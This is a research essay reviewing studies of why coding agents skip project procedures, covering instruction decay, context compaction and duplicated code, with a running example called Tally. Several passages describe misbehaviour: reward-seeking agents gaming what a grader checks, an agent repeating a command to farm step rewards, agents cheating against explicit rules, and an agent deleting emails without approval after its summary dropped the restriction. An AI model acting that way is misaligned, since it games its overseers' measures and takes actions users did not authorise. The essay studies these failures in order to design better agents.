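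Outcome rewards can teach a model something about individual steps if the outcome depends on them. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models rewarded only for their final verdict on a piece of work also got better at finding the first mistake in it. On records of agents' work, accuracy rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points on average, depending on the model. The gains were smaller and less even than in mathematics, where checking the answer usually means checking each line. The paper notes that agents often fail because an action is missing, so there is no faulty step to find. Tally's missing changelog entry is this kind of failure, and a test of the code wouldn't detect it.

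### Whether more varied training would help

A fixed sequence of steps for fixing bugs is useful only for that task, so the habit should help less often if a model's training covered a much wider range of work. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a mathematical framework for why traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments.

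One strategy that works everywhere is to find and follow the local instructions, provided that the reward depends on following them. Another is to work out what the grader checks and do that. The framework's own example of a general strategy is seeking reward, and *Physics of RL*, which describes a simpler mathematical model, also hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. If the grader only runs tests, a reward-seeking agent has no more reason to write Tally's changelog entry than an agent with a fixed habit. More varied training might therefore weaken the agent's habitual order of work without getting it to follow the project's.

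### Training models to follow a plan

Liu and colleagues want developers to teach models to follow the plan they are given, instead of building task-specific plans into them. Some researchers have tried directly rewarding models for following the given plan.

In the first of three training stages in *PilotRL* (2025), a stronger model writes several plans for a task and picks the best. The model being trained then tries to carry out that plan. Its reward is the sum of three scores, for using the right output format, for acting in line with the meaning of the plan's current step, and for how well it does on the whole task.

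*Plan Before Search* (2026) has the model write its own plan, a list of sub-questions to look up. The model earns rewards for its answer, its format, and keeping its reasoning close to the plan. The plan reward is based on the average word overlap between each sub-question and the corresponding piece of reasoning, with a threshold that keeps the model from earning more by copying the plan word for word. A model could still earn this reward by writing about a step in the right terms and then doing something else.

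*Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers* (2025) moves furthest away from rewarding results. It rewards a planner for how complete its tool use is, whether or not the final answer is right. For Tally, a comparable reward would give credit for running `make check` and creating the changelog file, even if the agent failed to fix the crash.

In the first two methods, the plan helps complete the task, and the model has no reason to depart from it. A project's procedure is often different because its steps may add nothing that a test can measure and may contradict what the model learned elsewhere. A training set that teaches models to follow such procedures would need similar tasks whose procedures conflict with one another, so that only a model that reads the procedure could do well.

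Rewarding steps risks teaching the model to collect the rewards and neglect the task. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a formal condition that rules this out. At each point in a run, every action that maximizes the total step reward over the rest of the run must also be among the best for the final outcome. If a worse action's total is higher than a better one's, or equal to it, the model may learn the worse action. For example, if Tally's agent got a reward each time it ran `make check`, it could raise its total by running the command over and over.

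A technique called potential-based shaping avoids this. The developers assign a value Φ to each state of the task, such as the number of prescribed steps completed so far, and the agent receives an extra reward of Φ(new state) − Φ(old state) after every action. Over a whole run, these rewards add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start). If the developers set Φ to the same value at the end of every run, all runs from the same start get the same total extra reward, so the shaping doesn't change which actions are best.

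But this also means the shaping can't make a changelog entry worth writing. The agent gains a point for the entry and loses it when the run ends, so its total reward is the same with or without the entry. The extra reward may help a model learn faster, but, as with SelSkill, following the maintainers' steps raises the total only if the measure of success includes them.

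## Losing the procedure during long work

Suppose Tally's agent has the four steps in its context and follows all of them for its first bug. The user then asks it to fix fifteen more bugs in the same session. The next few fixes include changelog entries, but some later ones don't. The agent had the procedure and could follow it, so something about the session must have changed its behaviour.

### How an early instruction loses influence

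Liu and colleagues suggest that an instruction given at the start competes with everything the session adds later, including file contents, error messages, tool calls and the model's own reasoning. The model also chooses each action largely based on the latest results. If a test has just crashed, the error message suggests an obvious next step, but the changelog rule doesn't apply until the fix is done.

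The record grows quickly. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports an average of 154 turns and 8 million tokens per problem for the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next. If that total counts the whole context again at every turn, the average context is about 52,000 tokens. Tally's four steps take up around 60 tokens, roughly a tenth of a percent of that context.

An agent may lose the procedure because of attention, the part of the model that determines how much each earlier token affects the next one. In simplified form, earlier token i gets the weight wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ e^(sⱼ), where s is a relevance score and the sum runs over all the tokens in the context. The weights add up to 1, so each new token reduces the share left for the others. Suppose each of the 60 tokens in Tally's procedure scores 5 points higher than any other token, which gives it about 148 times the weight. The procedure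 then gets 90% of the total weight when the context has 1,000 other tokens, but only 15% when it has 50,000. A real model runs many such calculations in parallel and can learn scores that offset this dilution, so the example shows only how an instruction could lose influence.

Earlier research on long contexts mostly tested whether models could find information when the prompt indicated what to look for. *Lost in the Middle*, a well-known 2024 study, found that models answered questions best when the relevant passage was at the start or end of the context and worst when it was in the middle. An agent working on the sixteenth bug report has to recall the changelog rule without such a cue, because nothing in the report prompts it to look for one.

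### One comment in 16,050 functions

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested whether agents keep to a rule that requires no judgement. A line in `CLAUDE.md` told Claude Code to begin the body of every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. A program checked each function for the comment. Without the instruction, it appeared in none of 1,669 functions, so any `// @tracked` comment in the other runs was a response to the rule.

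McMillan varied four features of the context file in an experiment covering 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions, mostly with Sonnet 4.6 on a small web project.

| Feature | Settings | Functions with the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Top, a quarter down, middle, three quarters down, bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
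| Number of context files | One, two, four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting rule in a second file | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these features had a detectable effect. In the last test, `AGENTS.md` prohibited such comments inside functions, but the agent added them just as often. A Bayesian analysis favoured "no effect" by a factor of about 10 for length and about 19 for contradiction.

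The evidence on position and number of files is weaker. The largest observed gaps were about 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about the same size, so a true gap of 10 points would still fit the data. McMillan nevertheless states that the design rules out effects above about 6 points for these two features.

This experiment therefore doesn't support Anthropic's advice to keep `CLAUDE.md` under 200 lines, at least as a way to improve compliance with a simple rule. However, even the longest file, at 250 lines, was only two or three thousand tokens, far fewer than a long session adds.

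### The decline within a session

Compliance fell as the agent wrote more code. With each additional function, the odds that it would include the marker fell by 5.6% on average (95% confidence interval 4.9–6.3%). Odds here are the probability of including the marker divided by the probability of omitting it.

If an agent starts a session with 80% compliance, its odds of complying are 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. After 15 more functions, the odds are 4 × 0.944¹⁵, or about 1.69. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability of 1.69 ÷ 2.69, or about 63%. If Tally's changelog entries followed the same pattern, with one entry per bug, the agent would write the entry for the first bug 80% of the time and the entry for the sixteenth about 63% of the time.

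Few real sessions would follow this curve, because the rate depends heavily on the task. The table applies the rate from each of McMillan's three longer tasks to the same 80% starting point.

| Task | Compliance over all functions | Change in odds per function | What 80% becomes after 15 more functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a login system | 72.7% | +0.5% (no detectable trend) | 81% |
| Restructure a sidebar | 45.1% | −4.5% | 67% |
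| Build an analytics page | 71.3% | −16.9% | 20% |

The sidebar task had much lower compliance than the analytics task, even though its compliance declined more gradually, because the agent was already omitting markers near the start. In component files (reusable pieces of the interface), the agent marked 66% of the first three functions in the sidebar task and 98% in the analytics task. From the sixteenth function on, it marked 24% and 14%, respectively. Only the sidebar task consisted mainly of changing existing code, but the tasks differed in too many other ways to attribute the lower compliance to that.

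Compliance in the login task had no overall trend, but in its component files it fell from 90% to 55% and then rose to 84%. Across all tasks, compliance also seemed to recover late in the session. McMillan attributes this mostly to a change in the kind of code, as more of the late functions were in page and layout files, where the agent had added markers throughout.

About two-thirds of sessions had at least one unmarked function, and in those the first omission typically came at the fourth function. The agent still marked 55% of functions after that, so it hadn't simply lost the rule. An agent that skips the marker by its fourth function may never have taken proper account of the rule, which is a different problem from stopping after twenty functions, and the 5.6% average combines both.

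The early omissions also suggest that dilution isn't the full explanation, since the context is still fairly short at that point. The number of functions written predicted compliance better than the number of turns did. The agent may be copying its own recent code, so that each unmarked function makes another more likely. Or the later functions may be of a kind the agent tends to leave unmarked anyway. They did differ from earlier ones in size and in how often they were a single line, but McMillan couldn't establish whether this caused the decline.

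McMillan noticed the decline while looking through the results and hadn't planned to test for it, so the finding needs replication. The decline also appeared in a second, larger project and with Opus 4.6, although Opus 4.6 complied less overall than Sonnet 4.6 (54.9% against 67.7%). Opus 4.7 reached 82.0%, but it ran in a newer version of Claude Code with extra reasoning switched on, and in a quarter of its trials it asked a question instead of writing code. None of the three is among the strongest current models, and the experiment can't show whether the decline is smaller in newer ones.

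Adding a one-line comment is also a poor proxy for following a procedure. McMillan says the results may not carry over to the instruction "always run the test suite before reporting completion", which is nearly the same as Tally's step C. An agent can add the comment while it is already writing the function, but to comply with step C it has to stop editing, run a command and deal with the result.

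### Many rules at once

Real context files contain many rules, and some tests suggest that agents struggle to follow them all. *OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 217 coding tasks in the Claude Code, Kilo and Droid harnesses. Tasks had an average of 33 yes-or-no checks, based on rules from system prompts, user requests, context files, skills, tool descriptions and saved notes. Three language models judged the full trajectories.

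The models passed 80–86% of the individual checks, but they passed every check in only 10–28% of tasks. A gap of this kind would arise even without overload, because more rules mean more chances to miss one. If an agent follows each of n rules independently with probability p, it follows all of them with probability pⁿ. For the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, p was 0.856, so its expected rate of following all 33 rules would be 0.856³³, or about 0.6%. Its actual rate was 28%, so its failures must have clustered in certain tasks.

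A longer list of rules makes a perfect run less likely even if the agent follows each rule as well as before. To show overload, researchers would have to find that adding rules lowers compliance with the existing ones. Ding and colleagues didn't run the same task with shorter and longer lists, so their results can't show whether overload occurs.

In their comparison of shorter and longer runs, most models satisfied all the checks less often as the number of turns rose, though Opus 4.5 held up well. This fits the decline McMillan reported, but harder tasks take more turns and probably trigger more rules, so length may not be the cause.

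Agents had more trouble with rules in skills than with saved notes. On tasks built around a skill, Opus 4.5 passed every check 58.45% of the time and MiniMax-M2.1 only 12.33%. Skills contain procedures more often than saved notes do, but Ding and colleagues didn't separate the effect of following a sequence from other differences between the tasks.

A separate set of 32 tasks, each with one deliberate conflict, showed that contradictions mattered too. Models followed the project's documentation in 6–39% of cases, depending on the model, when the harness's system prompt contradicted it, and in 4–33% when the user's request did. McMillan tested a contradiction between two project files, neither of which outranks the other the way a system prompt or user request outranks documentation. A user who writes "just fix it quickly" is therefore a greater risk for Tally's maintainers than a stray line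 in a second context file.

In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) studied how surrounding text affects a model's use of a rule. They examined 142 failed runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3 in simulated jobs such as airline customer service. Whether airline customers could change a booking depended on when they bought the ticket, their cabin and their membership level. Breaches of airline rules accounted for 21% of the failed airline runs with GPT-4.1 and 50% with o3.

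When the researchers presented the rules in isolation, the models applied them correctly. An agent that had miscalculated an average during a task also got it right consistently when the prompt contained only the numbers. Song and colleagues conclude that the other text in the context was distracting the models.

A prompt that contains only one rule also shows the agent which rule matters, whereas during the task the agent has to notice that a request for a new flight falls under the modification policy. Some of the failures may therefore occur because the agent doesn't recognise when a rule applies, which would also explain why an agent that knows Tally's changelog rule forgets it at the end of a fix. The models in this experiment are now old, so their failure rates are mostly of historical interest.

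These findings are compatible with McMillan's because length, number of rules and complexity are separate variables. McMillan's longer files probably contained more rules, since the filler imitated real context files, but the rule under test was always a single line that required no decision. An agent could add the marker as often with a 25-line file as with a 500-line one, and still mishandle a conditional policy in either. None of the three studies varied only the number of rules. McMillan cites two benchmarks from 2024, LIFBench and LongGenBench, in which adherence fell with longer contexts and more complex instructions, but models have changed a lot since then.

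For Tally, this suggests that simplifying a complicated rule may improve the changelog more than deleting unrelated lines from `AGENTS.md`. For example, "Add a file to `changes/` for every bug fix" is easier to apply than "add one if the fix affects users, unless the affected feature is experimental".

### Repeating the plan every five steps

If an instruction fades during a session, the obvious remedy is to repeat it. Liu and colleagues tested this by reinserting their standard four-phase plan into the context every five steps. All four models fixed more bugs than when they received the plan only at the start, and the benefit remained when the researchers looked only at bugs with consistent results.

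| Model | Bugs fixed | Plan compliance with reminders |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | More | Higher |
| GPT-5 mini | More | About the same |
| Devstral-small | More | About the same |
| DeepSeek-R1 | More | Lower: 0.71 instead of 0.76 on bugs it fixed, 0.42 instead of 0.72 on the others |

Liu and colleagues describe compliance as similar for every model except DeepSeek-V3, but DeepSeek-R1's published scores clearly fell. On the bugs it failed to fix, DeepSeek-R1 covered only 28% of the plan's phases, so many of those runs must have ended early. It had trouble formatting tool calls in other settings and may have had the same trouble here.

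The reminders raised success in all four models but compliance in only one, so they probably helped in some way other than restoring skipped steps. Liu and colleagues report that reminders kept agents from wandering off, for example into unrelated folders. A message such as "keep working on the reported bug" might have done the same. Tally's maintainers want agents to follow the steps themselves, so the experiment supports using reminders there less strongly than the success rates suggest. The experiment's plan was also close to what some of the models do by habit, unlike writing a changelog entry.

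Short reminders add few tokens. Over 154 turns, a reminder every five turns would repeat Tally's 60-token procedure about 30 times, adding 1,800 tokens. Repeating the 818-word median context file from Zarzycki's census that often would add nearly 25,000 words. It makes more sense to repeat only the procedure, or to deliver one step at a time.

Most reminders sent at a fixed interval also come at the wrong moment. McMillan recommends hooks that repeat a rule during the session, though the experiment didn't test them. In Tally, a hook could give the agent this reminder right after each edit in `src/`: "Before you finish, run `make check` and add a file to `changes/`."

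Song and colleagues tested something similar in their simulated jobs. When the airline agent looked up a customer's bookings, the results showed whether the rules allowed changes to each one. The booking tool also blocked forbidden changes. With these and several other improvements, GPT-4.1's failures in 30 airline tasks fell from 12 to 9, but the number of rule violations stayed at 3. The researchers counted only the first failure in each run, so removing an earlier mistake could add a rule violation to the count. With so few runs, the test can't show whether the hints helped.

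Reminders can also target the agent's specific mistakes. Ding and colleagues took tasks in which a model had failed some checks, added those checks to the user's request as explicit requirements, and reran the tasks. The share of tasks with every check satisfied rose from 21.4% to 38.2% for ChatGLM-4.6 and from 38.4% to 45.6% for Opus 4.5. Some of the improvement may be luck, since a model that fails a check once might pass it on a second attempt anyway. Even with its failed checks listed in the request, the best model still failed at least one check in more than half of the tasks.

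### What a summary leaves out

In a long enough session, the instruction can disappear from the context. When the record approaches the limit of the context window, most harnesses have a model summarise the work so far, then throw away the old record and continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), Aider, OpenHands, Gemini CLI, Codex CLI and OpenCode do it automatically once the context reaches a set size.

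*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examines which of the users' instructions were kept in summaries of 44 real Claude Code sessions. Language models extracted 269 instructions from the text before a summary and checked whether the summary still contained them. The summaries omitted 19% of the instructions, or 24.5% according to a second judge.

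| Kind of instruction | Missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

Tally's procedure consists mostly of instructions about how to work. If each summary independently has a 35.9% chance of dropping such an instruction, the instruction has a 64% chance of remaining after one summary and a 26% chance of remaining after three. The 26% figure may be too low, because an instruction kept in one summary may have wording that makes later summaries more likely to keep it.

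Salle and colleagues suggest that a model summarises what it needs to continue the task. After the twelfth bug, a Tally agent might write: "Twelve of sixteen bugs fixed. Next: rounding error in tax totals." This is enough to continue fixing bugs, but it omits the four steps. The agent can recover much of the technical detail from the code, whereas if the user had typed the steps into the chat, they would not be recorded anywhere else.

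In a controlled test, three models rebuilt command-line programs under three rules against cheating, such as not accessing the internet. The harness's summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, but the first summary still left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth left out 1.93. Once a summary drops a rule, nothing restores it, because the next summary draws on the previous one.

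Averaged over all its summaries, GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 of the three rules, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. These differences between models could explain part of the rise in omissions between the first and tenth summary, if the models that drop more rules also produced more of the later summaries.

The loss didn't show up in ordinary benchmark scores. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 performed about equally well whether the harness summarised at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. A project that measures only whether its agents finish their tasks could therefore fail to notice when they lose the procedure.

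When an agent breaks a rule that its summary left out, the omission doesn't prove why the agent broke it. In the runs by Salle and colleagues, cheating began before the first summary, so the missing rules can't have started it. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a clearer case. A user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until instructed. The agent obeyed at first. The summary then left out the restriction and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval.

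That study also tested how often restrictions of this kind survive in coding sessions, and the best result was 28.6%. In the real Claude Code sessions, the figure for instructions about how to work was much higher, at 64%. Salle and colleagues note that the earlier tests used mostly open-weight models with smaller context windows and cut sessions off at 100,000 tokens, so the lower figure may not reflect how current commercial agents behave.

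Harnesses can reduce the loss by keeping instructions unchanged when they summarise earlier work. *AutoCompact* (2026) describes an agent that does this with the original task text. The agent also learns when to summarise, which should help because, as *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* points out, summaries at fixed intervals often come in the middle of a subtask and erase information the agent still needs. In Tally, such a summary could erase the record of a failed `make check` just as the agent was about to fix the problem.

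An agent can also delete old command output and file contents first, since they usually take up the most room. Salle and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which this worked as well as summarising, cost less and left the task prompt intact. Gemini CLI uses a second call to the model to check its summary, and *Inside the Scaffold* found no other agent that did so. Such a check could look for the project's procedure in the summary.

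Saving the full record to a file is less promising. Salle and colleagues told the agent where to find the file, but this didn't improve any model's task scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored lower on one benchmark. An agent that has lost a rule has no particular reason to search an old record for it.

Where Tally keeps its four steps therefore matters again after a summary. The steps survive if they are in the original task and the harness preserves that text, or if they are in a context file that the harness reloads. But if the agent read them in `CONTRIBUTING.md` or a skill, they are part of the record that the harness summarises. The agent can reopen the file, but only if something in the new context leads it to. Adding "Always include the path of any procedure you are following" to the summary prompt might be enough, though none of these studies tested it.

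## Rewriting code and scripts the repository already has

Some of a project's procedures exist as code that an agent only has to run or call. In Tally, `make check` runs step C. Suppose the project also has a helper function, `safe_ratio`, which divides two amounts and returns zero if the second one is zero. In the discount fix, the agent wrote its own handling for a total of zero instead of calling `safe_ratio`, and it wrote `try_discount.py` instead of running `make check`. Only replacing `make check` is process invention, since a helper function isn't a sequence of steps, but researchers have measured the rewriting of existing functions far more thoroughly.

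### Why a new version can look cheaper

To use `safe_ratio`, the agent has to find it without knowing its name, read it, and decide whether returning zero is right for an invoice. The agent then depends on code that may have bugs. Writing a replacement takes a few lines, similar to code the model has seen many times in training.

Suppose looking for existing code takes s actions, using it takes u, writing a new version takes w, and the repository contains something suitable with probability p. Looking first takes s + pu + (1 − p)w actions on average, so it takes fewer actions than writing straight away only if s < p(w − u). If looking takes two actions, writing takes two and using takes one, the condition becomes 2 < p, which is impossible because a probability is at most 1.

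A duplicate also creates extra work later, m, because someone has to find and fix each bug twice. Including m changes the condition to s < p(w − u + m). If m is ten actions, looking is worthwhile whenever p is above 2/11, or about 18%. But the agent's task ends before anyone does that work. A model doesn't calculate this before each action, but training that rewards only a passing result also leaves out m.

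### Five tasks in a row

*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RepoReuse, a benchmark that measures how often agents build on existing code. It has 75 chains of five related tasks in five Python libraries, including the plotting library seaborn. In each task, or turn, the agent writes a new file with about three functions. The files it wrote in earlier turns stay in the repository, but each turn starts in a fresh session, so changes from one turn to the next can't come from a session that has grown too long.

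The tasks come from an automated process:

1. A program maps which functions in the library call which others.
2. A language model follows the map and picks a few internal functions that could serve one task. From the second turn on, it also draws on functions from earlier turns.
3. The model writes a description of the task that doesn't name the library functions, and a reference solution that calls them.
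4. A program runs the reference solution to get the expected test results, and rejects tasks that an empty solution would pass.

The targets for each turn are the existing functions that the reference solution calls. From the second turn on, a turn has on average 1.9 targets from the library and 2.4 from the agent's earlier work. The task description lists the agent's earlier functions, describes each one, and encourages the agent to reuse them.

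Ma and colleagues use three main measures:

- **Recall** is the share of targets of which the agent read at least one line during the turn.
- **Reuse** is the share of targets that the agent's new code calls directly.
- **The duplicated-chain rate** is the share of chains in which the agent has rewritten at least one target so far. The agent counts as having rewritten a target if its new code doesn't call the target but does call at least 80% of the functions that the target calls. This applies only to targets that call at least three functions, not counting Python's built-in ones.

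Four models (GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3) each worked through all the chains in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, for 3,000 turns in total. The table shows averages over the eight model-harness combinations.

| | First turn | Fifth turn |
|---|---|---|
| Library targets read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Library targets reused | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Own earlier functions reused | 83.9% (second turn) | 69.1% |
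| Chains with duplicated logic | 13.8% | 50.8% |

Agents read much less of the library as the chain went on, yet they reused its functions almost as often. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents picked up the calls from their own earlier code. Agents in every combination read at least 98.9% of the functions they had written themselves, but their reuse of those functions still fell by about 15 percentage points.

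The measured rise in duplication is consistent with agents adding duplicates at a steady rate rather than an increasing one. A chain counts as duplicated from its first duplicate onward, so the share of duplicated chains can only go up. If every turn had the same independent 13.8% chance of adding a duplicate, 52% of chains would contain one by the fifth turn, close to the measured 50.8%. Even a steady rate leaves maintainers with more copies after every task.

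Pass rates barely changed over the turns, so a project that looked only at test results wouldn't have noticed any of this. But agents passed every test in only 28–72% of turns, depending on the combination, so Ma and colleagues exaggerate when they describe agents as solving "task after task correctly".

### Giving the agent its own source code

The agents had read their earlier functions but often didn't call them, so Ma and colleagues tested whether more information would help. They ran Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode with three versions of the note about earlier work. The earlier files were in the repository in all three.

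| Note in the task description | Own functions reused | Chains with duplicated logic by turn five | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 89.3% | 72.4% |
| List of functions and what they do | 67.8% | 69.3% | 71.9% |
| Complete source code | 29.2% | 94.7% | 70.2% |

Giving the agent the full source worked no better than giving it no note. Ma and colleagues conclude that the agent fails to build on existing code because it isn't disposed to, rather than because it lacks access to information.

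But the two notes differed in how they introduced the code as well as in how much detail they gave. The list began by telling the agent that the repository already contained these modules and encouraged it to reuse them. The source-code note said only that the agent had submitted these files in earlier rounds. It gave their paths but didn't say they were still there, so an agent in a new session could reasonably have treated them as a record of past work or as examples to copy from. Both versions came with a general instruction to reuse existing modules where it made sense, but that is weaker than telling the agent that these particular modules are available. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of the encouragement from that of the format. Adding the same opening sentences to the source-code note would have been a better test.

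The experiment shows that having code in the context isn't enough to make an agent reuse it, but that a short note can more than double reuse. So if agents are disposed not to reuse code, that disposition can be changed. For Tally, adding a line to explain what `make check` does and ask the agent to run it would probably help more than pasting in the whole `Makefile`.

The list also had a drawback. Agents with the list opened 13.5 files per turn, compared with 27.7 for agents without a note, and reused fewer library functions (50.5% compared with 58.9%). A context file that names only some of a project's tools could similarly make an agent less likely to find the others.

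### When an old function doesn't fit

In the fourth turn of one seaborn chain, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash wrote a function that centres a column of numbers within groups. The task in the fifth turn was to summarise centred values by category, and its description listed the earlier function. The agent read the function, then rewrote the centring and grouping from scratch. Its solution passed all ten tests but took 262 lines, compared with 68 for the reference solution, which called the earlier function.

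Reuse would clearly have been better in that case, but in others the agent may have had good reasons to start again. A chain continues after a failed turn, and on average agents failed at least one test in more than half of all turns, so some of the functions they were supposed to build on were faulty. The instructions also told them not to modify existing files, so an agent that found an almost suitable function couldn't add an option to it, as a developer could, and had to use it as it was or write another.

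The library functions were hard to use for a different reason. The task-writing model had to choose functions whose conventions aren't clear from their names and parameters. The researchers also deleted the library's tests and history, which normally show how people use a function. By the fifth turn, the list of the agent's own functions had grown from three to about twelve, which may account for part of the decline in reuse.

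The scoring could also make reuse look rarer than it was. It compares each solution with a single reference, so an agent gets no credit for calling a different function that also works, or for calling the target function indirectly through another one. The duplication measure is based only on which functions the code calls. It can flag new code that calls the same functions for another purpose, and it would miss a copy of a short helper such as `safe_ratio`.

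These explanations don't account for all the differences between models. In OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash reused 86.4% of its own functions and GPT-5.6 Terra reused 67.0%, although both had read nearly all of them. Each model was building on its own code, so differences in code quality may explain some of the gap, but the models' habits probably differ too.

### From functions to project commands

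Agents might be more or less likely to reuse a script such as `make check` than an internal function. The script is easier to find, because `Makefile` is in the top folder and its commands usually have plain names. But it may be harder to trust. An agent can test a function on sample data, whereas a release script might publish a package, which the agent can't undo. Bypassing a script is also harder to detect, because a rewritten function leaves a second copy in the repository, but an ad hoc command leaves nothing that a measure of duplication could pick up. RepoReuse also didn't give agents any procedure to follow. Its results make it plausible that agents bypass scripts they have seen, but can't be used to estimate how often.

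There is little direct evidence on commands. *SWE-MeM* (2026), a paper on memory in long sessions, includes the log of an agent working on Django, which has its own test runner. The agent opened the README, then tried `pytest`. It looked for Django's own command only after finding that `pytest` wasn't installed, so it might never have looked if `pytest` had been available.

In an example from *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark for unnecessary caution in coding agents, the agent did use the repository's existing command. Asked whether the tests currently passed, it read the `Makefile` and ran `make test`, which covered two whole folders and stopped with 86 errors because a package was missing. In the benchmark's answer key, the correct action was to run a single test file, so the judge marked the agent down for doing too much. One run of each kind is too few to estimate how often agents reuse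 existing commands or write their own.

The harness's instructions may also encourage ad hoc checks. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces a prompt that tells the agent to use the project's test runner, build script and package manager "rather than inventing one", presumably because agents had been inventing them. But according to the same prompt, a short script is enough to confirm the change if the task doesn't ask for tests, and the agent should normally remove the script afterwards. Tally's agent did this with `try_discount.py`.

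Projects can name their commands in the context file. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents use a tool more when a context file mentions it. Zarzycki found that 72.6% of repositories with such files already have rules on building, the development environment or delivery.

If only the result counts, writing new commands can be the better strategy. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 a catalogue of ready-made tools, a plain command line, or both. On 174 tasks in a simulated software company, agents with only the command line scored 22–25 percentage points higher than agents with only the catalogue. On 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law, the gap was 5–7 points. Adding the catalogue to the command line made no detectable difference.

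Those tools did general jobs, such as reading a file or sending a message, and didn't contain any organisation's procedures. An agent that skipped them lost only convenience. `make check`, however, contains settings the maintainers chose, and the agent can run it from the same command line, so the result isn't an argument against project scripts.

### Duplicates in real pull requests

The evidence from real projects is suggestive but weak. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared agents' and humans' pull requests in crewAI, a Python project. They turned every function into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scored each pull request by the highest similarity between any of its new functions and any existing function. The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for humans.

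The data come from 617 pull requests in one repository. Scoring each pull request by its highest similarity also favors small ones, because a pull request that adds ten functions has more chances of a close match than one that adds a single function. Huang and colleagues don't report adjusting for this. Agents and humans differed most at similarities between 0.3 and 0.8, where many pairs may be related code rather than duplicates.

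If agents often overlook existing code, reviewers might point it out. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, looked for this in 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests across 2,034 repositories. In 6.5% of them, the reviewer named something in the repository that the pull request hadn't touched. For example, one reviewer told the agent that an existing function was the more common way to do the job. Such comments were more frequent in larger repositories, but human pull requests showed a similar pattern, and the small excess for agents wasn't robust.

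This doesn't contradict the result from crewAI. A reviewer can name an existing function for many reasons besides missed reuse, and the method misses many references. Developers also open many agents' pull requests under their own accounts and may have corrected the code first. Reviewers may not notice duplicates. In the Python projects that Huang and colleagues studied, comments on agents' work were more neutral or positive in tone than comments on people's work.

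*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that on several measures of quality and later maintenance, agents differed more from one another than from humans. It didn't single out duplication, but RepoReuse found that duplication also varied between models. By the fifth turn, 25–33% of DeepSeek-v4.1-flash's chains contained duplicated logic, compared with 51–69% for the other models.

### Putting the procedure into one command

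If an agent is likely to improvise between steps, a project can give it fewer steps to carry out. *GENESIS* (2026), which describes agents for research on mobile networks, treats the text of a skill as guidance that an agent may reorder or skip. Where that would be unacceptable, the skill contains an instruction to run a script with specified arguments.

*Self-Evolving Skills via Surrogate-Guided Solve-and-Reproduce* (2026) provides the best evidence for this approach. The researchers had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write and revise skills for 86 tasks, and kept a skill only if a fresh agent could solve the task with it. All 77 skills they kept contained a script, though nothing required one. They then compared agents that used the skills with a version that ran the saved script without an agent.

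| | Fully successful runs | Tasks that passed in some runs and failed in others |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with the skill | 169 of 258 | 21 of 86 |
| Saved script alone | 177 of 258 | 3 of 86 |

The agent added variation but no successes overall. In a scheduling task, running the script was enough to pass, but an agent that then "repaired" the result failed. These scripts had an unusual advantage because the search had already tested them on the same tasks. A script for Tally would have to work for bugs nobody has seen yet, so it could cover only the steps that are the same each time.

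Saving code for reuse doesn't improve results by itself. Mak and colleagues encouraged agents to write tools and keep them for later tasks. The agents reused 42 of their 75 tools but scored no higher than agents that wrote new commands each time. A packaged procedure is useful when it contains something the agent wouldn't otherwise do.

Projects don't have to write the first version by hand. *RepoLaunch* (2026) describes an agent that reduces the record of another agent's work, including its failed attempts, to the few commands needed to rebuild and test the project. The agent then runs those commands to check that they work. *SWE-Hub* (2026) puts a standard command in front of each project's own test command and converts the output to a single format, because the original output was meant for people. GitLab's *Agentic Tool Development* recommends small skills that each do one well-defined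 job and that people can test separately and then combine.

Tally's maintainers could write a command called `make finish-fix`, which takes the agent's new test and a sentence for the changelog. It would do the following:

1. Remove the fix temporarily, run the new test, and stop if the test passes.
2. Restore the fix and run `make check`.
3. Write the sentence to a new file in `changes/`.

The agent would still have to write the test and the fix, which need judgement. But steps C and D would take one action instead of two, and the command would confirm that the test fails because of the bug, which an ordinary test run can't do. Based on RepoReuse, `AGENTS.md` should include a line that describes what the command does and instructs the agent to use it: "After every bug fix, run `make finish-fix`, which checks your test and writes the changelog entry."

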